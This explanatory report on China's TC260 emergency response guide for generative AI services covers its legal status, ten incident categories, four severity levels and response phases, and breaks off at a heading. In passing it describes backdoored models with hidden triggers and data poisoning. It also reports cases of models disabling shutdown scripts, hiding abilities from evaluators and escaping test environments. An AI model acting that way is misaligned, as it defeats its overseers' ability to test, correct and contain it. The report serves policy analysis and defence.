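# China's TC260 guide to emergency response for generative AI services: the 2024 draft and the 2025 final text

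## What is the guide, and what legal status does it have?

The Security Emergency Response Guide for Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南) is a Chinese document on how to prepare for and handle security incidents in chatbots, image generators and similar services. A security incident here is an event that harms a service, its data or society. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published a draft of the guide in December 2024 and the final text in September 2025. The guide is voluntary. It is neither a law nor a national standard, although some English-language coverage has called it a standard.

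TC260 wrote the guide for providers of generative AI services and the departments responsible for responding to security incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), by the news service MLex, describes those departments as government agencies. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, then sets out measures for four phases, from preparation to review. According to Digital Policy Alert, TC260 prepared it to help implement the Interim Measures, China's binding rules on generative AI services, which have been in force since August 2023.

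Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, call the guide the country's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI. Much of the guide applies older national standards to generative AI. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) traces its classification method to a 2023 standard and its preparation-phase management measures to a 2017 standard.

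The word "security" in the guide's title translates 安全, which covers protection from both accidental and deliberate harm, according to the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. English splits these into "safety" and "security", and translators have to pick one. For example, the official cover of one Chinese national standard, from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), gives its English title as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), while CSET translates it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. An incident under the guide therefore need not involve an attacker. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes an example from the draft in which an AI system produced misleading medical information.

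### TC260 and the ranks of Chinese documents

TC260's full name places it within the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards agency, but in practice it works close to the regulator. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says TC260 wrote many of China's technical AI standards and places it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over online services, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator. TC260's voluntary documents have no legal force, but providers have some reason to read them closely because they may indicate what the CAC regards as good practice.

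The legal force of a Chinese document on AI depends largely on who issues it and in what form. The Interim Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), are an example of binding rules. The heads of seven government bodies signed them, including those of the CAC and the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cite four national laws as their basis, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

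China's national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. The standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory and took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *TC260 National AI Standards*, an overview by the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. The basic security requirements for generative AI are a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which SAMR and the Standardization Administration issued jointly in April 2025, with effect from 1 November.

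A text labelled "recommended" can carry more weight than the label suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe the tests in GB/T 45654-2025 as ones a provider must pass before offering a model to the public, because the standard supplies concrete criteria for the assessments that the Interim Measures require. CSET is more doubtful, at least about the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

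A practice guide ranks below all of these. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a later draft in the series on the secure use of AI applications, defines practice guides in its preface. They are technical documents related to standards, which the committee's secretariat organises and publishes to spread knowledge of standards and give practical guidance. The issuer is therefore the secretariat, the committee's administrative office. The market regulator and the Standardization Administration issue national standards, but they do not issue practice guides. China Law & Practice's *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) also lists the secretariat as the issuer of the emergency response guide.

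A low-ranking guide can still have many contributors. For the 2026 draft of another guide, TC260 credits government research institutes and two state banks alongside Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Ant Group. If the emergency response guide had a similar drafting group, some of the companies it addresses helped write it, but one guide's drafting list is weak evidence about another's.

A provider does not commit a breach merely by ignoring the guide, but the same conduct may violate a binding rule on the same subject, such as a duty to report an incident.

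### From the draft to the final text

Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* records that TC260 accepted comments on the draft from 18 to 31 December 2024, not quite two weeks. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* reports that TC260 allowed nearly four weeks, from 26 January to 21 February 2025, for comments on its plan for a system of AI security standards.

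The guide's basic design stayed the same after the consultation. MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024) reported that the draft had ten types of incident and four grades of severity, and the final text has the same number of each.

The final text, version 1.0, is dated 15 September 2025, just under nine months after the draft. Sources disagree about when it came out. Digital Policy Alert and China Law & Practice both use 15 September. MLex reported that TC260 issued the guide on Monday 22 September, and Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) gives the same date. LexisNexis lists 23 September as the date of promulgation. TC260 most likely finished the document on the 15th and publicised it a week later. The address of the official file, which Zhang and colleagues cite, also contains the date 15 September,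 so that is the better date for the text itself.

### Why it is not a draft national standard

The document has been a practice guide from the start, and it stopped being a draft in September 2025, so describing it as a "draft national standard" is wrong on both counts. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* reproduces the title of the official consultation notice in a rough English translation, and that title already includes the name of the practice guide series.

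The guide is easy to mistake for a standard, partly because it shares most of its Chinese title with GB/T 45654-2025, which is a national standard. Trivium China calls the guide a standard in its headline. Werner attributes the draft to a "China National Cybersecurity Standards Practice Guidelines Committee", which seems to be the name of the series mistaken for the name of an institution.

A national standard on the subject would probably have the title 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南, with the same prefix as GB/T 45654-2025 (网络安全技术, "cybersecurity technology"). No draft under that title appears to have been published as of December 2026. One could still be in preparation, because a national standard is approved as a project before its text appears. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for recommended national standards* describes a batch of nine cybersecurity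 revisions in July 2025. The national agency allowed about 16 months for them, and TC260 assigned them to its working groups. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted notice on approval of cybersecurity standards* reports that TC260 announced the approval of 28 more projects in August 2025.

The emergency response guide could become a national standard, as an earlier TC260 document did. CSET notes that GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024 and the finished standard in April 2025, 14 months after the original document. Zhang and colleagues cite Chinese scholarship on a broader move from "soft law first" towards a mix of soft and hard law, which they think is relevant to how TC260's non-binding texts might gain legal force. But GB/T 45654-2025 is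 a recommended standard, not a mandatory one, and 15 months after the guide's final text was published, there is no public sign that TC260 has started turning it into a standard.

### The policy setting

The guide dates from a period when Chinese leaders began to discuss AI as a possible source of emergencies, but the draft came too early to have been written on their orders.

In September 2024, three months before the draft, an international group of AI experts called on governments to set up institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, as Zhang and colleagues recount. The group included the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan. TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding overview of AI risks and countermeasures, the same month.

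The National Emergency Response Plan, China's master plan for disasters and crises of every kind, followed in February 2025. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it jointly to replace arrangements from 2005, according to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the plan, writing that China now classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI.

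The plan's wording supports a more modest reading. In the full text that Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, "AI security" appears once, at the end of a long list of things that local governments and departments should monitor. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, crop pests and unusual financial movements. The section that classifies emergencies does not mention AI. It classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, and makes the CAC's Party-side office responsible for coordinating the response to them. A serious failure of a generative AI service would presumably count as one of these incidents, so the regulator that TC260 works with would coordinate the response.

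The plan also counts companies' emergency plans as part of the national system of plans, and writing such a plan is among the first things TC260 recommends in the guide. The plan requires any organisation where an emergency occurs to act at once to contain it and to report truthfully to the local authorities. The guide therefore adds detail for generative AI providers within a general system that already gave companies a role.

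The clearest political endorsement came on 25 April 2025, at the Politburo's first collective study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", in the English translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). TC260's draft was already four months old, so Xi's remarks can't have prompted the project, but they may have helped advance the final text or raised its standing.

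### A related proposal at the ITU

Chinese organisations have since proposed work on the same subject at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency, which publishes voluntary international standards called Recommendations. On 19 November 2025, two months after the final text of the guide, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a state-owned telecoms group, the phone maker Vivo and South Korea's Soonchunhyang University submitted ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item X.sim-gai* (2025). The ITU registered the project that December, and its entry, ITU's *Guidelines for security incident management of generative artificial intelligence services* (2025), lists China Unicom, China Mobile, Alibaba, Ant Group and the Korean university as supporters. The project aims to help providers prepare for, detect, respond to and learn from incidents,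 and is due to be completed in December 2027.

The original sponsors submitted ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) on 24 August 2026, for a meeting that opened two weeks later. The ITU restricts the draft to registered users.

The public record doesn't establish that the proposal is an international version of TC260's guide. The ITU entry doesn't mention the guide, and the proposal's government sponsor is the industry ministry, whereas TC260 works under the CAC. The proposal's sequence of preparing, detecting, responding and learning resembles the guide's four phases, but ordinary cybersecurity incident management follows much the same sequence, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the proposal is based on the guide.

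## What counts as an incident, and how is its severity graded?

TC260 sorts incidents by type and then grades them by severity. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260 took its ten types from GB/T 20986-2023, a recommended national standard for cybersecurity incidents in general. ChineseStandard.net's sales page, *GB/T 20986-2023 English PDF*, translates the standard's title as "Guidelines for category and classification of cybersecurity incidents". "Classification" there means grading by severity, which may be why some English summaries of the guide treat the two steps as one.

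### The definition and the ten categories

GB/T 20986-2023 defines an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or the data and applications in it, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The causes it lists include human action, attacks, vulnerabilities, hardware or software faults, and force majeure. A draft Beijing standard on emergency plans for government departments, *政务部门信息安全应急预案编制指南* (2025), reproduces the definition. A single wrong answer that hurts nobody probably doesn't qualify, although the definition sets no minimum size for the effect.

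The table lists the ten categories with sub-types from the Beijing standard, which may differ slightly from the national ones because Beijing lets departments merge or refine them. The examples in the last column don't come from the guide.

| Category | Some of its sub-types | Possible example in a generative AI service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious programs | Viruses, Trojans, ransomware, cryptomining | Ransomware locks the servers that run a chatbot |
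| Cyberattacks | Denial of service, stolen credentials, backdoors, supply-chain attacks | An attacker floods an image generator with requests until it stops working |
| Data security | Leaks, theft, tampering, data poisoning, privacy violations | Users' conversations leak |
| Information content security | False information, pornography, terrorist material, fraud | A chatbot gives false medical advice |
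| Equipment and facility failures | Technical faults, physical damage | A cooling failure shuts down a data centre |
| Improper operation | Abuse of permissions, mistakes, copyright violations | An engineer switches off a content filter by accident |
| Hidden dangers | Vulnerabilities, faulty configuration | A researcher finds an unprotected database |
| Abnormal behaviour | Unusual access or traffic | One account sends millions of queries in a night |
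| Force majeure | Natural disasters, accidents, public health events | A flood destroys servers |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above | |

The "hidden dangers" category is broader than the definition suggests because it includes vulnerabilities that a provider finds before anyone exploits them, when they have not yet caused harm.

Werner mentions only three categories from the draft: network attacks, content and data. MLex and LexisNexis give the same three as examples from the final text. These three probably matter most for generative AI, and they need more explanation than the others.

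### Content, data and cyberattack incidents

A generative AI service can produce harmful material itself in reply to an innocent question, and can repeat it to everyone who asks something similar, whereas a content incident on an ordinary website usually begins when a person posts something.

According to Werner, the draft's case studies included biased or discriminatory output as well as false information. The Beijing standard has no sub-type for discrimination, so a provider would presumably put such a case under the content sub-type for violations of people's rights. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for testing models before release, explicitly covers discrimination. Zhang and colleagues count 31 risks in that standard, including unfair commercial practices and unreliable service.

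Data incidents take some unfamiliar forms in generative AI. A model can retain sensitive details from its training data in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of its non-binding overview of AI risks, warns that users can coax these details out of a model. A provider can therefore have a data leak even if nobody has broken into a database. Data poisoning, or corrupting data so that a model learns or repeats something false, can also happen after training. TC260 describes attackers altering the documents, web pages or stored memories that a service consults when it answers.

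A generative AI service can be the target of a cyberattack or a tool for carrying one out. Trivium China mentions attacks on such services, while Zhang and colleagues list AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents the guide covers. A provider can detect an attack on its own servers, but if a customer uses its chatbot to write malware and then attacks someone else, the provider may learn of it only when an investigator traces the code back to the chatbot.

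Zhang and colleagues also list model tampering and backdoors. An attacker tampers with a model by changing its parameters, and so its behaviour. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the input, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests can easily miss this because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. The backdoors in the general standard are probably the older kind, concealed ways into a computer system, and a security team could close all of them and still be running a backdoored model.

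Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine specialist tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 央广网, the website of China's national radio, 2026).

A single attack can fall into several categories. Suppose someone poisons a model's training data to plant a backdoor, which later makes a chatbot spread false information. The poisoning is a data incident, planting the backdoor looks like a cyberattack, and the chatbot's answers are a content incident. LexisNexis reports that TC260 considered causes, threats, attack methods and harms when classifying incidents. In this case these factors point to different categories, and the English summaries of the guide don't include a rule for choosing between them.

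### The four levels

According to MLex, the final text of the TC260 guide grades an incident on three factors: the importance of the affected service and data, the seriousness of the business loss, and the harm to society. These closely match the factors in the general standard, GB/T 20986-2023, which the Beijing standard lists as the importance of the system, the extent of its loss and the effect on society.

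Digital Policy Alert translates the draft's levels as "particularly severe" (Level 1), "severe" (Level 2), "moderate" (Level 3) and "general" (Level 4). The English summaries don't give the criteria for each level. Werner writes that an incident could reach Level 1 if, for example, it involved a manipulated model, or harmful content that disrupted public safety.

Other Chinese grading schemes give some idea of how the three factors might combine. The Beijing standard considers importance and loss together, so the same outage can count as more serious when it hits a more important system. If a government system in the second of China's security protection grades goes down, the incident stays at the lowest of the four main levels for up to two hours. For a more important system, in the third grade, the limit is 30 minutes.

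*网络安全事件分级指南*, a grading annex that appears to belong to the CAC's 2023 draft reporting rules, lists several conditions for the most serious level, any one of which is enough. These include an especially severe loss in an important system and an especially serious effect on national security, social order, the economy or the public interest, regardless of the loss to the system's owner. If TC260 uses the same approach in the guide, a chatbot's answers could cause a Level 1 incident even if the chatbot kept running and its owner lost no money. Werner's example about public safety fits that reading.

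There is no clear evidence that TC260 changed the grading between the draft and the final text. The first factor may differ, since Digital Policy Alert describes it in the draft as the impact on business operations and data, while MLex describes it in the final text as the importance of the affected services and data. A real change would matter because a service's importance is different from the damage an incident does to it. But the general standard already used importance as a factor in 2023, so it is more likely that Digital Policy Alert summarized the draft loosely.

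### An example: false medical information

Werner reports that the draft's case of misleading medical information prompted swift action to stop the information spreading and correct it. The case belongs under information content security, where the Beijing standard has a sub-type for the spread of false information. Werner doesn't give the case a severity level, and the levels suggested below are estimates that don't come from TC260.

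Suppose a general-purpose chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common painkiller. Twenty people see the answer, the provider corrects it within an hour, and nobody follows the advice. The business loss and the harm to society are both close to zero. This would be Level 4 at most, because Beijing's lowest main level includes incidents that harm particular people or organisations but have almost no effect on society, and this case is milder.

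Now suppose the same answer spreads on social media, thousands of people take the wrong dose, and hospitals begin to admit them. The provider's direct losses might still be small, but the social harm would justify Level 2, or Level 1 if there were enough poisonings to disrupt public safety.

It is hard to grade severity by how many people saw a chatbot's wrong answer. The grading annex counts a million views or 100,000 reposts as the largest scale of spread, but only for harmful content that an attacker has placed on a government portal, major news site or similar platform. A chatbot may give the same wrong answer in many thousands of private conversations, which have no public view count, so the provider would have to search its own records to find out how many people received it.

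The importance of the service could also change the result. If the chatbot belonged to a hospital whose doctors relied on it, even 20 wrong answers might justify a higher level.

### Does the guide cover the gravest risks?

Trivium China calls the guide a "content control standard" in its headline, although its summary also mentions cyberattacks. The two case studies that Werner describes, on bias and false information, support the headline's emphasis on content. The guide's formal scope is broader, since only one of its ten categories is about content. But TC260 borrowed the list from a general standard, so the list is weak evidence of the committee's priorities, and content may still have been its main concern.

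Zhang and colleagues similarly find that Chinese AI rules as a whole mainly target content and security harms and do less to prevent catastrophes. They define a catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They discuss how AI could cause one by helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, or by escaping its developers' control and acquiring resources to copy itself and gain power.

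They think a country must act before such harm appears, because once it does, the emergency may already be under way. They compare their approach to building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. Grading incidents by the damage they do is closer to limiting losses than to prevention.

They propose that Chinese regulators require "frontier safety policies", which several Western AI companies already have. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and which safeguards it will then apply. For example, it might test whether people with access to a model get further in planning a biological attack than people with only other tools. If the model crossed the threshold, the developer might restrict access to it or pause its release.

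Under the Interim Measures, providers whose services can influence public opinion must already register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues would also make registration depend on a frontier safety policy and a set of tests for catastrophic risk. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the developer has a plan before its models reach them. They suggest using tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, has already developed. As a precedent, they cite a February 2024 forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025, in which TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons.

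Part of the case for making this compulsory is that companies have not always kept voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies were among the 20 that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and none of the three has done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The Western company Anthropic also dropped a commitment in February 2026, to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

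Zhang and colleagues concede that the approach works mainly for foreseeable, measurable dangers. It also depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their commitments. Companies that audit themselves may underreport problems, while government oversight may make the requirements too rigid. Frontier safety policies mostly concern prevention and monitoring, not response and recovery, so the proposal complements the guide: a provider would still need a response plan if prevention failed.

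### Loss of control and the AI Safety Governance Framework

An AI system that escaped human control would fit awkwardly into the ten categories. The named sub-types of "abnormal behaviour" concern unusual access and traffic, not a model that acts against its operator's instructions. A provider could classify the incident by its effects. In March 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the AI agent OpenClaw might misinterpret a user's instructions and delete emails or production data. The guide would cover that case because data loss is a sub-type of data security incident. If a model resisted shutdown but did no other damage, a provider would have to classify the incident as a technical fault or as "other".

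TC260 does address loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, which has the same date as the guide's final text, introduced principles for grading AI risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Zhang and colleagues note that this version made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's website.

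Version 3.0 focuses more on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Version 3.0 now lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots, separately because their actions can affect the physical world. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or escaped a test environment and broke into real external systems. It also warns that agents pursuing legitimate goals could start cyberattacks on their own and cause large incidents without warning.

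TC260 wrote the guide for services, so it may not cover a model's escape from a test environment. A developer could have a serious incident of this kind with a model it has not yet offered to any user.

TC260 lists three dimensions for grading risk in version 3.0: the setting in which people use an AI system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 2.0 had much the same three. According to 央广网, the new version puts more emphasis on grading and on matching safeguards to the level of risk. Grading a risk differs from grading an incident under the guide, because a developer can grade a risk before anything has gone wrong. The "level of intelligence" dimension comes closest to what Zhang and colleagues want, but a developer can't use it alone to decide which safeguard a test result requires.

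TC260's framework calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules did little to prevent such harm. Wen expects regulators to use the framework as a standard when they assess companies.

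## What should a provider do before, during and after an incident?

TC260 divides emergency response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. Zhang and colleagues trace this sequence to the Emergency Response Law, whose four phases China has applied to natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. They use the law's names for the phases and so call the last one "recovery and reconstruction". In the guide, however, recovery is part of the response phase, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the last phase is for learning from the incident. This suits software better, because a provider may have a chatbot running again within hours, whereas rebuilding after an earthquake can take years.

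The TC260 guide probably also draws on ordinary cybersecurity practice. EPI's *Security Incident Management*, which refers readers to the international standard ISO/IEC 27035, lists five stages: planning, detection and reporting, assessment and decision, response, and lessons learnt. The guide has much the same steps but treats assessment and decision as the start of the response.

To illustrate the phases, suppose a company runs a chatbot with two million users. At six one evening, an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to replace the model's parameter file with an altered copy. The altered model behaves as before, except that it gives a fraudster's number when someone asks for a bank's customer-service number.

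### Preparation

TC260 recommends that a provider start with a response strategy, a detailed management plan and specific measures for different categories and levels of incident. The strategy would set general priorities, such as whether to keep a service running while staff investigate a doubtful alert, and the management plan would assign the work. TC260 also recommends a standing response team, regular training and emergency drills.

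LexisNexis reports that providers should follow section 5.2 of GB/T 20985.1-2017, the standard behind these management measures. The English title of *GB/T 20985.1-2017* (2017) ends with "Principles of incident management" and is almost word for word that of ISO/IEC 27035-1, which the International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2016), published a year earlier, so the Chinese standard is probably an adoption of the international one. In the international standard's 2023 edition, section 5.2 is the "plan and prepare" phase, according to ISO (2023). According to a companion standard from ISO (2016), the main points of that phase include an incident management policy, the commitment of top management, and up-to-date security policies for the whole company and for each system.

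ISO intended its principles for organisations of any type or size, so a bank or an airline would recognise this part of the guide. A company that already manages cybersecurity incidents properly has done much of the work and has to add the parts that concern AI.

A provider also has to decide how many plans to write. Ten categories and four levels give 40 combinations, and few companies would write a plan for each. It would be more practical to write one plan for each category the company thinks likely, with extra steps for the more severe levels. The altered chatbot shows a weakness of planning by category. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, lists model tampering as a cyberattack, but the problem for users is false information. If the company's cyberattack plan involves only its network engineers, they may not think to check what the chatbot has been telling people.

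The draft made the response team responsible for evaluating an incident, activating the right plan and acting at once to limit the damage, according to Digital Policy Alert. The team needs enough authority to do this, and EPI recommends choosing members for their power to make decisions as well as their technical skill. In the chatbot case, the company should decide in advance whether the engineer on duty at night can take a service with two million users offline or has to wake an executive first.

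The technical measures are more specific to generative AI. Digital Policy Alert lists a knowledge base of security risks, keyword libraries, data protection, secure system configurations and stronger defences against attacks. A keyword library is a list of words and phrases that a filter looks for in users' questions and the model's answers. Keyword filters are fast and cheap to run, but they only catch listed terms, so they would miss a fraudster's phone number. AI Safety in China adds regularly updated test libraries, which are presumably collections of questions for checking a model's answers.

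Secure configuration would help more in this case. If two people had to approve every change to the model file, one stolen password would not have been enough to alter it. The company should also keep a clean copy of the model where an intruder can't reach it, and record the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one parameter changes.

Many Chinese providers seem to neglect this kind of protection. The police inspected registered AI models and services during 2026, and the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau described the results in *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a notice of 6 December. The bureau found that most operators still concentrated on reducing wrong outputs from their models and had no verifiable control over how people used the outputs and data. It told companies to fix ordinary vulnerabilities as well as those specific to AI, and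 not to use AI's special nature as an excuse for neglecting basic security.

TC260 also recommends that providers cooperate with outsiders. Zhang and colleagues, who have graver emergencies in mind, suggest two ways to do this. A company could vet outside experts in advance and call on them to help repair a model, or it could exchange warnings with competitors. As a precedent for exchanging warnings, they cite an agreement to share risk information among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

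### Monitoring and early warning

In this phase, a provider decides what to monitor, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 recommends real-time monitoring of system traffic and of a model's inputs, outputs and parameters.

Inputs may show that someone is trying to get the model to produce malware. Outputs may contain illegal material or a user's private data. A change in the parameters suggests tampering, and unusual traffic may come from a flood of requests or an intruder copying files. In the chatbot case, the inputs would look normal because the users are asking ordinary questions. The outputs would look normal too, unless the company compared the phone numbers in them with the banks' real ones. The company would detect the tampering if it regularly computed the parameter file's fingerprint and compared it with the one on record.

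English accounts of the guide don't give thresholds for an alert, so the provider probably has to set its own. Setting one for outputs is hard because there are so many. If a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and a detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, staff will face about 10,000 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. A fingerprint check of the model's parameters has almost no false alarms, since the parameters of a deployed model should change only when the provider updates it.

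The check would not catch an open model that somebody had altered before the company downloaded it. The company would have recorded the altered file's fingerprint as the correct one, so every later check would pass. It would have to rely on monitoring outputs or on user complaints to detect the problem.

There is some evidence that monitoring a service catches misuse. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI, which has detected and stopped scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that relied on its models. In those cases the users were the wrongdoers, so this doesn't show that monitoring would catch a tampered model whose users are its victims. Monitoring conversations also raises a privacy problem. Zhang and colleagues think a company can monitor conversations while protecting users' privacy, and they cite Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how people use its models.

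Suppose the company in the example checks the fingerprint daily at 2 a.m. The check finds a mismatch and alerts the engineer on duty eight hours after the intruder replaced the file. An hourly check would have cut the delay to an hour or less.

### Response

Digital Policy Alert lists the steps of this phase as assessment and decision-making, activation of a response plan, investigation, handling of the incident, recovery, and testing of the service. A team would probably do some of these at the same time or return to earlier ones as it learned more.

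At two in the morning, the team knows that the file has changed but not what the altered model does, so it can't grade the incident confidently. A manipulated model can mean a Level 1 incident, as in Werner's example from the draft, but an alteration that hurt nobody might be mild. By morning, the team has searched the night's conversations and found that 600 people received the false number and a few dozen of them have lost money. AI Safety in China gives a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. The fraud looks less serious than that, so Level 3 would be a reasonable estimate.

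The hardest decision is whether to suspend the service, and the team has to make it before it knows any of this. Werner lists suspension and "system adjustments" among the draft's responses, which vary with an incident's severity. AI Safety in China describes suspension and retraining as containment measures in the final text. Neither source ties suspension to a particular severity level, so the choice appears to rest with the provider.

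Other Chinese guidance is blunter. Zhang and colleagues report that in March 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw had spread through Chinese companies and local governments, the state-backed AI Industry Alliance told organisations to "shut down, handle, trace, and rectify" any risks as soon as they discovered them.

A provider can also suspend only part of a service. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people because of a problem with the content, but left the rest of the service running. This works when the provider knows where the fault lies. The team in the example doesn't yet know what else the intruder changed, so it should take the whole chatbot offline. The case for doing so would be weaker if a hospital depended on the chatbot overnight, because suspending it would also cause harm.

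The team should save the altered file and the login records before it restores anything, or it may destroy evidence. It also has to block the stolen account so that the intruder can't use it to replace the file again.

Recovery is easy if the company has a clean copy of the model and slow otherwise. Retraining makes sense when the training data are corrupt or no trustworthy copy exists, but it can take weeks for a large model. In this case, retraining would be a waste of time.

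The team then tests the system before resuming normal service. Like other backdoored models, the altered one could have passed ordinary tests, so a matching fingerprint is much better evidence than test results that the restored model is the original. The team should still repeat the questions from the 600 conversations, in case the intruder also changed another part of the system, such as a database the chatbot uses. A retrained model would have no earlier fingerprint to match, so the company would have to decide how much testing was enough.

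The company must also decide whether to warn the 600 users. Accounts of the guide mention notifying regulators but not users. A warning is urgent here because some of them may not have called the number yet.

### Reporting under the guide

TC260 recommends immediate reporting for incidents at Levels 1 to 3 and routine reporting for those at Level 4, according to Digital Policy Alert.

AI Safety in China describes the guide as "requiring" companies to notify regulators, which is too strong for a voluntary document. Neither account names a regulator, defines "immediate" in hours or lists what a report should contain. Binding rules set a four-hour limit for reporting incidents rated "relatively large" or above, according to Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025). They don't specify how to report the mildest, "general" incidents, as DLA Piper's *China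 new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) points out.

The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 therefore matters most for reporting. A provider can't be sure of the level until it has investigated, but an immediate report can't wait for a full investigation. The provider also makes the first assessment itself, and has a reason to put a doubtful case at Level 4 to avoid having to report urgently to the regulator.

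A cautious company would report the incident under a provisional grade and correct the grade later. In the chatbot case, it could report during the night that someone had altered the model, that the service was offline and that it didn't yet know how many users were affected. It could send that number in the morning.

### Review and improvement

According to AI Safety in China, TC260 recommends that providers conduct an audit after an incident, then update their strategy, manuals and training. Digital Policy Alert also lists regular evaluations, simulation exercises and systematic management of lessons learned, so a provider should continue this work even without a recent incident.

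The company in the example would need to examine how the intruder got the password, why one account could replace the model, and why eight hours passed before anyone noticed. It could add requests for bank numbers to its test library and the method of attack to its risk knowledge base. It could then run the same incident as a drill with staff who weren't on duty that night. It would also have to decide how often to hold drills and whether to let outsiders conduct the audit.

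Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for failures without punishing the people involved. The engineer whose password the intruder stole probably knows best how it happened, and is more likely to be honest if telling the truth won't get them fired.

Good records also matter for legal reasons. A notice from the police cyber bureau says the most common kind of sham compliance is buying security equipment without using it and announcing rules without following them. It warns that if a company can't prove it has carried out a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of poor management. The notice concerns duties under binding law and doesn't mention TC260's guide. Still, if a provider copies the guide's recommendations into its internal rules but never holds a drill, inspectors could hold those rules against it. Providers should keep dated records of their drills,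 alerts and decisions, including the reasons for each severity grade.

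## How does the guide relate to the Interim Measures and to binding reporting rules?

Although the guide is voluntary, many of the events it covers trigger binding duties. The Interim Measures govern illegal content, complaints and inspections. The Incident Reporting Measures set deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. The CAC issued them on 11 September 2025, four days before the date on the guide's final text. A provider may have to comply with both sets of measures in the same incident. Digital Policy Alert links the guide to the Interim Measures but doesn't mention the Incident Reporting Measures.

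### The Interim Measures

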